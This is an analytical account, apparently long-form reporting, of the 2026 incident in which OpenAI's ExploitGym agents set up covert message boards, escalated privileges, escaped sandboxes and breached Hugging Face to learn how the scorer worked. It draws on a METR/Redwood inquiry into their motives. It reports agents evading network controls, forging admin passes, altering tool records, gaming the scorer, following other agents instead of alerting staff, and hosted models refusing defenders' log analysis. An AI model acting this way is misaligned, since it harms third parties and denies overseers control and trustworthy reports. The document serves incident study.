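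### When the hosted models refused

The responders first gave the attack log to leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. The analysis required the models to read the intruder's commands and hostile code, and the providers' safeguards blocked many of the requests. The first disclosure did not name the models, but Forlini reports that the later account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused "a large part" of the work.

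The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face hasn't said how much time it lost. Other companies might lose much more time, since few have Hugging Face's hardware or its staff's experience with open models. The loss in quality was probably small. Forlini cites Business Insider's report that GLM-5.2, then about a month old, was comparable to recent American models.

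Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. This mattered because Hugging Face suspected that the intruder might be running on a hosted commercial model. If it had sent the log to a model provider, it might have given the evidence to a company whose product was involved in the attack.

The refusals soon led to a political argument. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handled without trouble. Delangue said responders couldn't work with tools that refuse to examine hostile code or that flag their accounts during an incident. He has a commercial interest in open models, but his complaint is fair.

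What the providers should have done is less clear. A safeguard based only on the text of a request can't distinguish a victim's log from an attacker's notes. Providers also can't simply trust users who say they are defending a company, because the GTG-1002 group had got round Claude's safeguards with almost exactly that claim. Providers were also under pressure to be strict. In June, the US government had used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that somebody had defeated the cyber safeguards of one of them. Checking responders' identities in advance might solve part of the problem, but Lee argues that a promised exception is no substitute for a local model that the team has already tested. Hugging Face gives similar advice, and adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

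Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers. Neither of Forlini's articles includes a reply from Anthropic, and there seems to be no public answer to the complaint.

### Containment and the report to the police

Hugging Face closed the weakness that had let the intruder in, removed the intruder's footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked the credentials it knew the intruder had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened the rules on what may run on its internal machines, and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

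According to Lee, the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't distinguish the scattered test code from real rootkits. Lee thinks rebuilding is better than trying to trace an attack path that the agent may partly have invented. He is surely right about recovery, since a rebuilt machine is clean whatever the intruder did to the old one. Whether rebuilding was also better for the investigation depends largely on whether the team copied the disks first, which Hugging Face doesn't mention in its disclosure.

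The company also brought in outside forensic specialists, whom it did not name, to investigate and to review its security policies. It reported the incident to unnamed "law enforcement agencies", apparently including the FBI. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai (2026), in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report of 24 July, write that the FBI learned of the break-in before OpenAI noticed its agent's part in it. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* repeats this order of events but relies on Reuters, so it is not independent confirmation. On 29 July, Forlini still regarded the contact with the FBI as unconfirmed.

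By early October 2026, no police body appears to have said publicly whether it had opened an investigation, and the FBI declined to comment to Reuters and to Fortune. When OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Delangue said that day that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the main US anti-hacking law. The most visible official follow-up came from Congress, where Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

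### How the two investigations met

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in as a customer. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it asked whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at either company seems to have linked OpenAI to the break-in that day. Satter and colleagues' sources, who include Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, put the first communication about the hack on or around 20 July, so they either didn't know about the earlier enquiry or didn't count it.

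By 20 July, OpenAI was investigating an alert of its own. Its agents had stored files in an account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it preserved from the account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference was that OpenAI discovered through this exchange that it was responsible for the intrusion.

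The matching credentials alone did not prove much, because users had left a number of Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and two unrelated intruders could have picked up the same ones. OpenAI concludes only that the match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident.

But Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the host name of OpenAI's internal package store and the same Organization 1 storage account. The host name might have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI was a customer and its systems could have had legitimate reasons to contact Hugging Face. The storage account is much harder to explain innocently. One investigation found it through the victim's machines and the other through the agents' files, and two separate intruders would have little reason to share it. Together, the three matches make coincidence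 very unlikely.

Hugging Face had the host name but still couldn't identify the intruder's owner, which is a little surprising. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name, and a machine's name can be meaningless to outsiders. The name could also have looked like another decoy, or like a sign that the intruder had broken into OpenAI too. Somebody is more likely to recognise such details if investigators publish or exchange them early.

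OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this publicly the next day. That identified the operator, but Hugging Face still needed OpenAI's records because the matches contained nothing about the agents' instructions or whether anyone at OpenAI had been watching. On 25 July, Delangue publicly asked OpenAI to release complete records of the agents so that independent researchers could study them. According to *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was still reviewing the incident and planned to publish a technical report in the coming weeks.

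## OpenAI, May to July 2026: missed signals and containment

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong three times before the company's agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates of these occasions and of the eventual containment, but it seldom identifies who made the decisions. Much of the trouble involved the internal package store, which ran on JFrog's Artifactory software.

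### Late May: notes between agents

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to get online through the package store and failed, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential that let them write to the store, so they didn't have to break in.

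By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make the store fetch material from the internet for them. Around then, an unnamed "internal team" saw an agent using the message board, as well as unauthorized internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team made of this, whom it told or whether it stopped any run. A note asking for a missing file looks harmless, and the team may have taken it for a curiosity. Overlooking the internet access would be harder to excuse, because OpenAI had blocked it on purpose.

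Whatever the team did, the message board and the internet access both stayed open. According to Willison's timeline of OpenAI's Black Hat talk, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June and gave it access to the same store. This was apparently the unreleased research model that later carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI confirms that the research model trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. If the team had closed both in the sixteen days after 26 May, the model would have had fewer chances to learn to use them. It might still have picked up similar habits, since OpenAI later found that agents had improvised such channels during the training of some of its other models.

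### 27 June: the run continues

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package store and created two administrator accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks which network entry points are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the store as an improvised message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

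The responders had correctly established which process was acting, but they seem to have spent much less effort on whether the instructions or the set-up allowed what it did. ExploitGym agents are allowed to attack their practice targets, but the package store was a service that many other research jobs shared, not a practice target. A hacking test produces hostile-looking traffic all day, and the on-call staff could not stop the run for every port sweep. But it was strange, even for a hacking test, that agents from separate runs were leaving each other messages.

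The search may also have been too shallow. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone finding the new administrator accounts on 27 June, and the first such discovery it reports was on 5 July. The agents' scripts first ran inside the store on 29 June, so responders might have prevented this by stopping the run in the day or two before.

Outsiders can't check what the agents' instructions allowed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the agents' prompt and did not respond when she asked about it. A clear prohibition in the prompt would make the decision of 27 June look worse. If the prompt didn't cover shared services, the people who wrote it would deserve some of the blame.

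### 5 to 7 July: a fast repair

Late on 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it failed. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the outage prompted the internal investigation that revealed the compromise. OpenAI's report also mentions an alert from its monitoring systems on 5 July, but by then the agents had held administrator rights for more than a week. They might have kept those rights longer if they had used the store less heavily.

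WIRED asked why the alert came a day after the outage, and OpenAI hasn't explained the delay. It may be partly because 4 July was a public holiday and a Saturday. The other two security alerts, on 27 June and 19 July, also came at weekends. OpenAI doesn't say how many people were on duty.

This time, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories, scripts that could run commands, and changed settings. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had opened the incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt store online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, under five and a half hours later. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable routes and limited the requests that agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July.

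The repair was quick and competent, and it briefly worked. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July (still the afternoon of 7 July in San Francisco), agents reached a public website again. By 16:01 UTC they had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names because they could no longer leave files as before.

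The responders had treated the problem as a flaw in the store. The agents still had the same reasons to get out, because the new runs used models with the same training and many of the tasks were still beyond them. Before restarting, OpenAI needed to know why its agents had taken over the store, and two days was probably too little time to find out.

The storage that responders had preserved probably held much of the answer, because the agents had kept their notes there as files. OpenAI doesn't say when anyone first read those notes. Preserved evidence helps later investigators, but it only helps the decision to restart if someone reads it first.

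An earlier online timeline from OpenAI lists the rebuilt store under 8 July, which would mean tests had resumed before the repair. The technical report's exact time of 01:16 on 6 July is more credible, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

### 19 to 21 July: from alert to disclosure

OpenAI's report mentions no alert between 8 and 19 July. During that time, the agents broke out of their sandboxes, entered Hugging Face, and took over the package store a second time. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet before the agent found a way round them. The blocked attempt could have been a useful warning, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone saw it.

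At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from the store's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, three minutes after one agent solved a hacking challenge. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine underneath the store and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so responders had reason to distrust the tool.

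The response took five and a half hours, which was too slow for this incident, though it would have been respectable for an ordinary break-in early on a Sunday. The responders were right to stop the runs. According to OpenAI, nothing yet connected the alert with Hugging Face, so they acted because of what the agents were doing inside OpenAI. On 27 June, staff had known of milder behaviour of the same kind and had let the run continue.

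OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when the two companies compared their evidence, and announced it on 21 July. That was prompt for a company naming itself as the culprit, but the first account gave few details. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that the company was still investigating. The full report appeared 36 days after the announcement.

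### Why leaders missed the earlier signals

OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the messages between agents meant. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It does not explain why the information didn't reach those leaders, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

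OpenAI says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety incident or security incident, and it plans to define which behaviour staff must report and who may pause a run. Presumably, the on-call staff in June had no written rule for agents that coordinate across separate runs. They would have had to judge for themselves whether to contact an executive at the weekend about a strange but apparently harmless discovery.

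Each signal also looked less serious alone than all three did together. The May team saw messages and forbidden internet access. The June responders saw a port sweep during a hacking test. The July signal was a broken server with a security flaw, a familiar problem for any security team. Hugging Face had caught the intruder by linking several weak warnings, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have linked these three signals, which were spread over about six weeks. Forlini adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. They would have been well placed to say whether an agent was supposed to be using the package store this way.

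The amount of data was another difficulty. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026).

Commercial pressure probably mattered too. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes emails, seen by its reporters, from two employees who warned top executives months before the incident. They worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time, and the employees said no additional security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal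 channels for reporting them. The newspaper discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the emails are stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint would be.

The emails don't show that OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July to meet a release date. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, but in the same evaluations it was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release.

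OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' chain of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already understood the incident when it made the comparison. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the on-call staff did not act on the alert on 27 June.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) rightly emphasizes the failure of incident response. The agents used some previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI could hardly have patched in advance. But its staff knew enough on 27 June to stop the run, and enough on 5 July to keep the tests off for longer.

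### Containment, step by step

OpenAI's response from 19 July was far more thorough. The table lists the main steps in the order in which OpenAI reports them.

| Date | Step | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Responders began ending active ExploitGym runs | The agents at work in those runs | New runs, and programs that agents had started elsewhere |
| First hours of 20 July | They shut down six pods (groups of running programs) that agents had created | Programs that might outlive the test runs | Pods that nobody had found |
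| First hours of 20 July | They disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages | Reading and posting in those places | Notes in other places, including outside accounts |
| First hours of 20 July | They removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Logins through those accounts | Administrator rights that an agent could forge without an account |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from launching at all | A repeat of the same test | The same models at work on other tasks |
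| 20 July | It initially denied all outbound network access to the research sandboxes | New connections to the internet | Data and credentials already outside |
| From about 20 July | It wiped known compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage | Hidden footholds on those machines | Stolen secrets that still work elsewhere |
| By 23 July | It shut down jobs using the research model's family and locked away the weights | Use of the copies it knew about | Copies missing from its list |
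| 25 July | It stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it | Further learning, and further actions by those models | Similar habits in other models |
| 29 July | It found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family | Use of that copy | Any other copy it had overlooked |

Removing accounts was among the weaker measures, because the store recognised administrators by a digitally signed pass. On 13 July, the agents had stolen the key that signs these passes. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the key and the tools for using it in files left over from the earlier activity, and issued themselves a new pass. If responders had deleted every false account but left those files in place, an agent could have regained administrator rights almost at once. OpenAI later took the better step of removing the store from this research environment.

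Blocking outbound access was the strongest measure against harm to other companies because it applied to every agent, whatever its task. OpenAI also had to check whether its systems could be reached from outside. During the 19 July activity, agents had set up load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, and may have exposed a small part of the research systems to the internet. OpenAI added controls to prevent agents from doing this again.

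None of these steps could retrieve data that had already left. OpenAI used a "controlled process" to preserve the agents' public files in the outside storage account at Organization 1 and then remove them. Preserving them first was useful because the files led OpenAI to the victim. Other people may have copied such files in the meantime, as the outside team described by SC Media did with the repositories it found.

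OpenAI ended the runs and cut general network access the next day, which is the wrong order for preserving evidence. But the agents controlled part of the infrastructure and were still spreading, so ending the runs quickly was defensible. Doing so probably destroyed some evidence in the sandboxes, though many transcripts survived. OpenAI doesn't say whether it copied the disks of the compromised machines before wiping them.

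### Locking away the model

Any saved copy of the research model's weights could be run again, and another team might start one without knowing about the incident. OpenAI moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

OpenAI kept the model's weights instead of destroying them. This preserves evidence, but the model is dangerous, so OpenAI has to guard the weights for as long as it keeps them.

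By 23 July, staff had reported that all jobs using the model's family were shut down, but OpenAI also writes that it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. The first statement may have covered evaluations and the second training, or the 23 July reports may have been wrong. Either way, OpenAI took five days to stop the main model completely after identifying its agents as the likely culprits.

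The checkpoint that turned up on 29 July shows how hard it is to lock away every copy of a model. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", which suggests that someone was still using it occasionally. Training can produce many checkpoints, and researchers copy them for their own experiments. To lock away a model in an hour, a company needs an up-to-date list of all its copies, running jobs and derived models, and OpenAI evidently didn't have one.

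Even a complete list would not settle which related models count, because OpenAI doesn't define "derivative models". A later version built on the same weights presumably counts. A model trained on the research model's answers may also have some of its habits, although its weights are different. It is also unclear whether the lock covered the other internal model, whose agents issued themselves a new pass on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release.

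GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved in the intrusion, is not on OpenAI's list of locked models. OpenAI argues that customers use it with safeguards that were absent from the test. In OpenAI's later experiments, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If that result is sound, it is a good reason not to withdraw a public product. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and it calls similar results for its coding product preliminary.

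### Who took part

Once it understood the scale of the incident, OpenAI brought in teams from across the company, and they reported regularly to its executives. Outside lawyers also took part, assisted by CrowdStrike and other outside specialists, an arrangement that can affect legal privilege. CrowdStrike's work included validating key findings, but OpenAI doesn't say which ones. JFrog reproduced the flaws in its product and tested the fixes with OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, studied the agents' behaviour. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review.

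Employees told The New York Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, make many everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, isn't closely involved. If so, the people leading the response were also judging the results of their own earlier decisions. This is common after a security incident, and the usual remedy is a review by outsiders with full access to the records.

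Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had both worked on it. OpenAI had dismissed all three a week before they wrote the letter, and they were defending their contacts with outside organisations, so they had a reason to stress how unclear the rules had been. Still, their description fits OpenAI's plan to specify more precisely which teams must take part and who may make which decisions.

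### When did OpenAI know?

Journalists and OpenAI have disagreed about this since July, partly because the question can mean several things. Their accounts of the break-in at Hugging Face are now close. The sources in the Reuters story, another version of the report by Satter and colleagues, said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July, and that staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. A spokeswoman for OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when Reuters asked her to describe them.

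A month later, OpenAI's report confirmed most of the story and added that a security alert had led staff to check the logs, which Reuters had been unable to establish. A single source also told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. OpenAI's report describes no such event, so that claim remains unconfirmed, and Reuters couldn't link those tests to the July incident.

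The dispute over the earlier behaviour is harder to settle. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew by late May that its models were reaching the open internet. Stuckey wrote in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", apparently referring to early July. Both statements can be true if an unnamed team knew and the security leadership, Stuckey's "we", did not. A company can't reasonably claim ignorance of something its employees have seen, but what went wrong depends on who knew. If the leaders had been told and had done nothing, replacing them would matter more than improving the reporting rules.

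The 27 June alert makes Stuckey's position harder to defend. The May team may have worked far from security, but the June responders were doing incident response, and the leaders of incident response were supposedly unaware. OpenAI's report says these responders linked the alert to an improvised message board, though it may describe the discovery in terms that became clear only later. Stuckey says the working theory at the time was "wildly different" from what OpenAI knows now.

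Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk says that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the July outage, while the technical report says that OpenAI preserved the store's storage. Both can be true if OpenAI kept a copy of the old store and built the new one without the messages. Deliberate deletion would mean that someone knew about the messages, whereas replacing the store could have removed them without anyone noticing them.

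By September, OpenAI's knowledge of its agents' earlier activity was still incomplete. The technical report had covered one use of a stolen Hugging Face credential on 13 May, but researchers told Reuters they had found probing beyond this. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face about the newly found activity. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks about a separate incident involving a German wiki, and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but this did not fully address the accusation about executives.

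The best evidence about the message board would be the 27 June incident ticket, with its original wording and the names of everyone who received it, but OpenAI hasn't published it. Fifteen state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve evidence, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena, so investigators may get to read the ticket.

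## The METR and Redwood inquiry: evidence about why the agents acted

After agents with a test to pass attacked another company, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They published their findings on 26 August without having seen OpenAI's technical report, which came out the same day.

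### The terms

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed. This question was worth asking, though it was also the most likely to shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

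OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. This left out the agents' use of message boards during training in May and their takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The terms also excluded the questions of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs.

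METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although it had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms in outline. METR states at the start of its report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. One noted redaction covers how the main model was trained and used, which could well be relevant to why it behaved as it did. OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred, so the public version paraphrases some of them.

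### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The original plan was a single two-day visit. METR began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. During the visit, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and a much fuller copy of the board. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, a method that tends to find what a company already knows about.

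On the second visit, the researchers picked messages from the board at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then searched for every ExploitGym run that had touched the main board and gave the researchers 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

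That brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The researchers also interviewed nine OpenAI staff in some depth. If the inquiry had ended after two days, they would have had to describe the attack from less than a third of the attackers' activity. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back. Cotra said the researchers learned only on their last day how the agents had organised themselves, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

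### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part, some perhaps only briefly.

Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the agents' motive was to steal the answers to the test. The inquiry found that they went to Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. According to METR, the agents had a general way to work out the answers within four hours. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check,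 so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers instead of spending days trying to get around one.

The evidence about why the agents acted comes mostly from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model read their transcripts for METR and tagged every reason it found, so one agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
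| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Some agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something interesting to share. The early explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The 97 agents also didn't provide independent evidence, because they had all been reading the same board.

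The test gave many agents a reason to cheat. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way, which they hadn't planned. OpenAI counted 198 tasks that no model had solved, only 22 percent of the total. The two figures may cover different things, or models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by cheating in OpenAI's earlier runs.

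A wish for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ended their own runs, or risked breaking them, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One had a large part of its computing budget left when other agents urged it to give up its run. It hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it had already disqualified itself by seeing the answer, and so had very little to lose. METR also found many agents sharing discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and very little of this sharing was explicit trade.

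### Did the agents disobey, or did other agents misdirect them?

OpenAI hasn't published the prompt, but METR describes its main points. The prompt instructed each agent to use one specified weakness in its practice target and warned that any other approach would fail. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Many wrote that it was not, including one that reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too.

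A few agents held back. One recognised another's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of the attack. A second decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. Such cases strongly suggest that the agents could have recognised that their actions were wrong.

The case for misdirection is that agents also received instructions from one another. A quarter of the joiners in the table mentioned an assignment, and one agent acted as a foreman, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents also sometimes treated the board as an authority that could forbid actions. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

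One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that training also taught them to accept orders from any agent they met, then OpenAI created the weakness. METR couldn't investigate this under the terms of the inquiry.

Misdirection can't explain how the trouble started. The agent that founded the main board had spent hours probing the package store for a way to cheat before it thought of contacting anyone, and it didn't know that an earlier board existed. It was also the first to suggest looking for Hugging Face credentials. Later agents had more encouragement, but it came from other agents, which had no authority to widen the task, and many of the later agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. The impossible tasks made disobedience more likely but didn't make it permissible. Most of the 700 seem best described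 as having disobeyed with encouragement.

None of the agents told a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent found a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board. An obvious remedy is to give agents a simple way to alert staff, though that alone wouldn't have led the agents that thought reporting wasn't their task to report.

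METR found that the agents reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks and only rarely about deceiving people. Cotra still found the incident alarming. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes her personal view that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The inquiry can do little to confirm or refute that view, because its terms excluded the question of whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

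### How good is recorded reasoning as evidence?

The agents' chain of thought is probably more candid than anything they would tell an investigator. They worked hard to make their actions look legitimate to the scorer, but METR found no sign that they disguised their reasoning for the same purpose. METR isn't sure why, but it raises the possibility that the models never learned to treat their chain of thought as something a scorer reads, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

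The agents' reasoning was candid but hard to understand, because they wrote in clipped phrases and private jargon, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had seen the answer. METR marks passages it couldn't interpret. The reasoning also shows what an agent intended, which may differ from what it did. One agent decided to wreck its own practice target to benefit the others, and METR couldn't tell whether it did so. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain altered tool records, so an investigator also has to check the recorded actions against other evidence.

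### Coverage and timing

To measure how much it had, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and had analysis agents search the final transcripts for their writers. The analysis agents found the exact action behind 93 of the messages. They matched six more to a likely writer without finding the action, and failed to place one. (The categories in METR's own table add up to 101, so there is a small counting error somewhere.)

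METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. This is slightly too confident, since one failure in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95 percent. METR estimates that it could read only a bit over 90 percent of the activity, because many transcripts end early or are missing parts that sandbox resets erased.

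The sample also suggests that no person was secretly posting often, because at most one of the 100 messages did not come from an agent. It can't rule out a person who posted once or twice.

All these percentages describe a single message board. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95 percent of the agents' communication through the package store. METR finds that estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully, and it knows that agents also passed files through outside services. The final search selected runs that had used the board, so it would have missed any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using it. The earlier sets, which OpenAI chose by other signs, may have included some such agents. The figures of 1,200 and 700 therefore count board users, and the number of attackers could be a little higher.

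Messages on the board might also have been altered or deleted before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. A day earlier, agents had gained enough control over the underlying machines to do this. METR thinks they probably didn't, because earlier attempts seem to have failed and the agents had little reason to try, but it had no transcripts from 19 July. It saw only one transcript from before the store was replaced on 6 July, which shows an agent discovering a message board already in use. The inquiry therefore had little evidence of how the agents first came to cooperate.

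The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing times in the time available. The researchers looked for points where an agent had learned the time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and assumed that the steps between those points were evenly spaced. If an agent saw the clock at 10:00 and again at 10:30, with 60 steps in between, they would estimate that the twentieth step happened at 10:10.

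To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and estimating a time is easiest where there are many of them. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which agreed with METR's estimates to within a few minutes. The estimates are precise enough to follow the attack from hour to hour, but they can't show which of two agents had an idea first if both acted within the same few minutes. This matters when one agent may have been following another.

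At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as leading the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what it was. The attack had already faded considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so an accident may have helped contain it.

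### Using an AI model to investigate AI agents

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), and the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5 percent of the attackers. Copies of Sol searched every transcript for particular behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and rated each example from one to five. Other copies read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, and wrote up the results in well over a thousand pages. The researchers then read selected messages and passages themselves.

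OpenAI first had to give METR and Redwood a version of Sol without its cyber safeguards, which had interfered with the analysis. Hugging Face's responders had the same problem in July, but they had no developer on hand to remove the safeguards.

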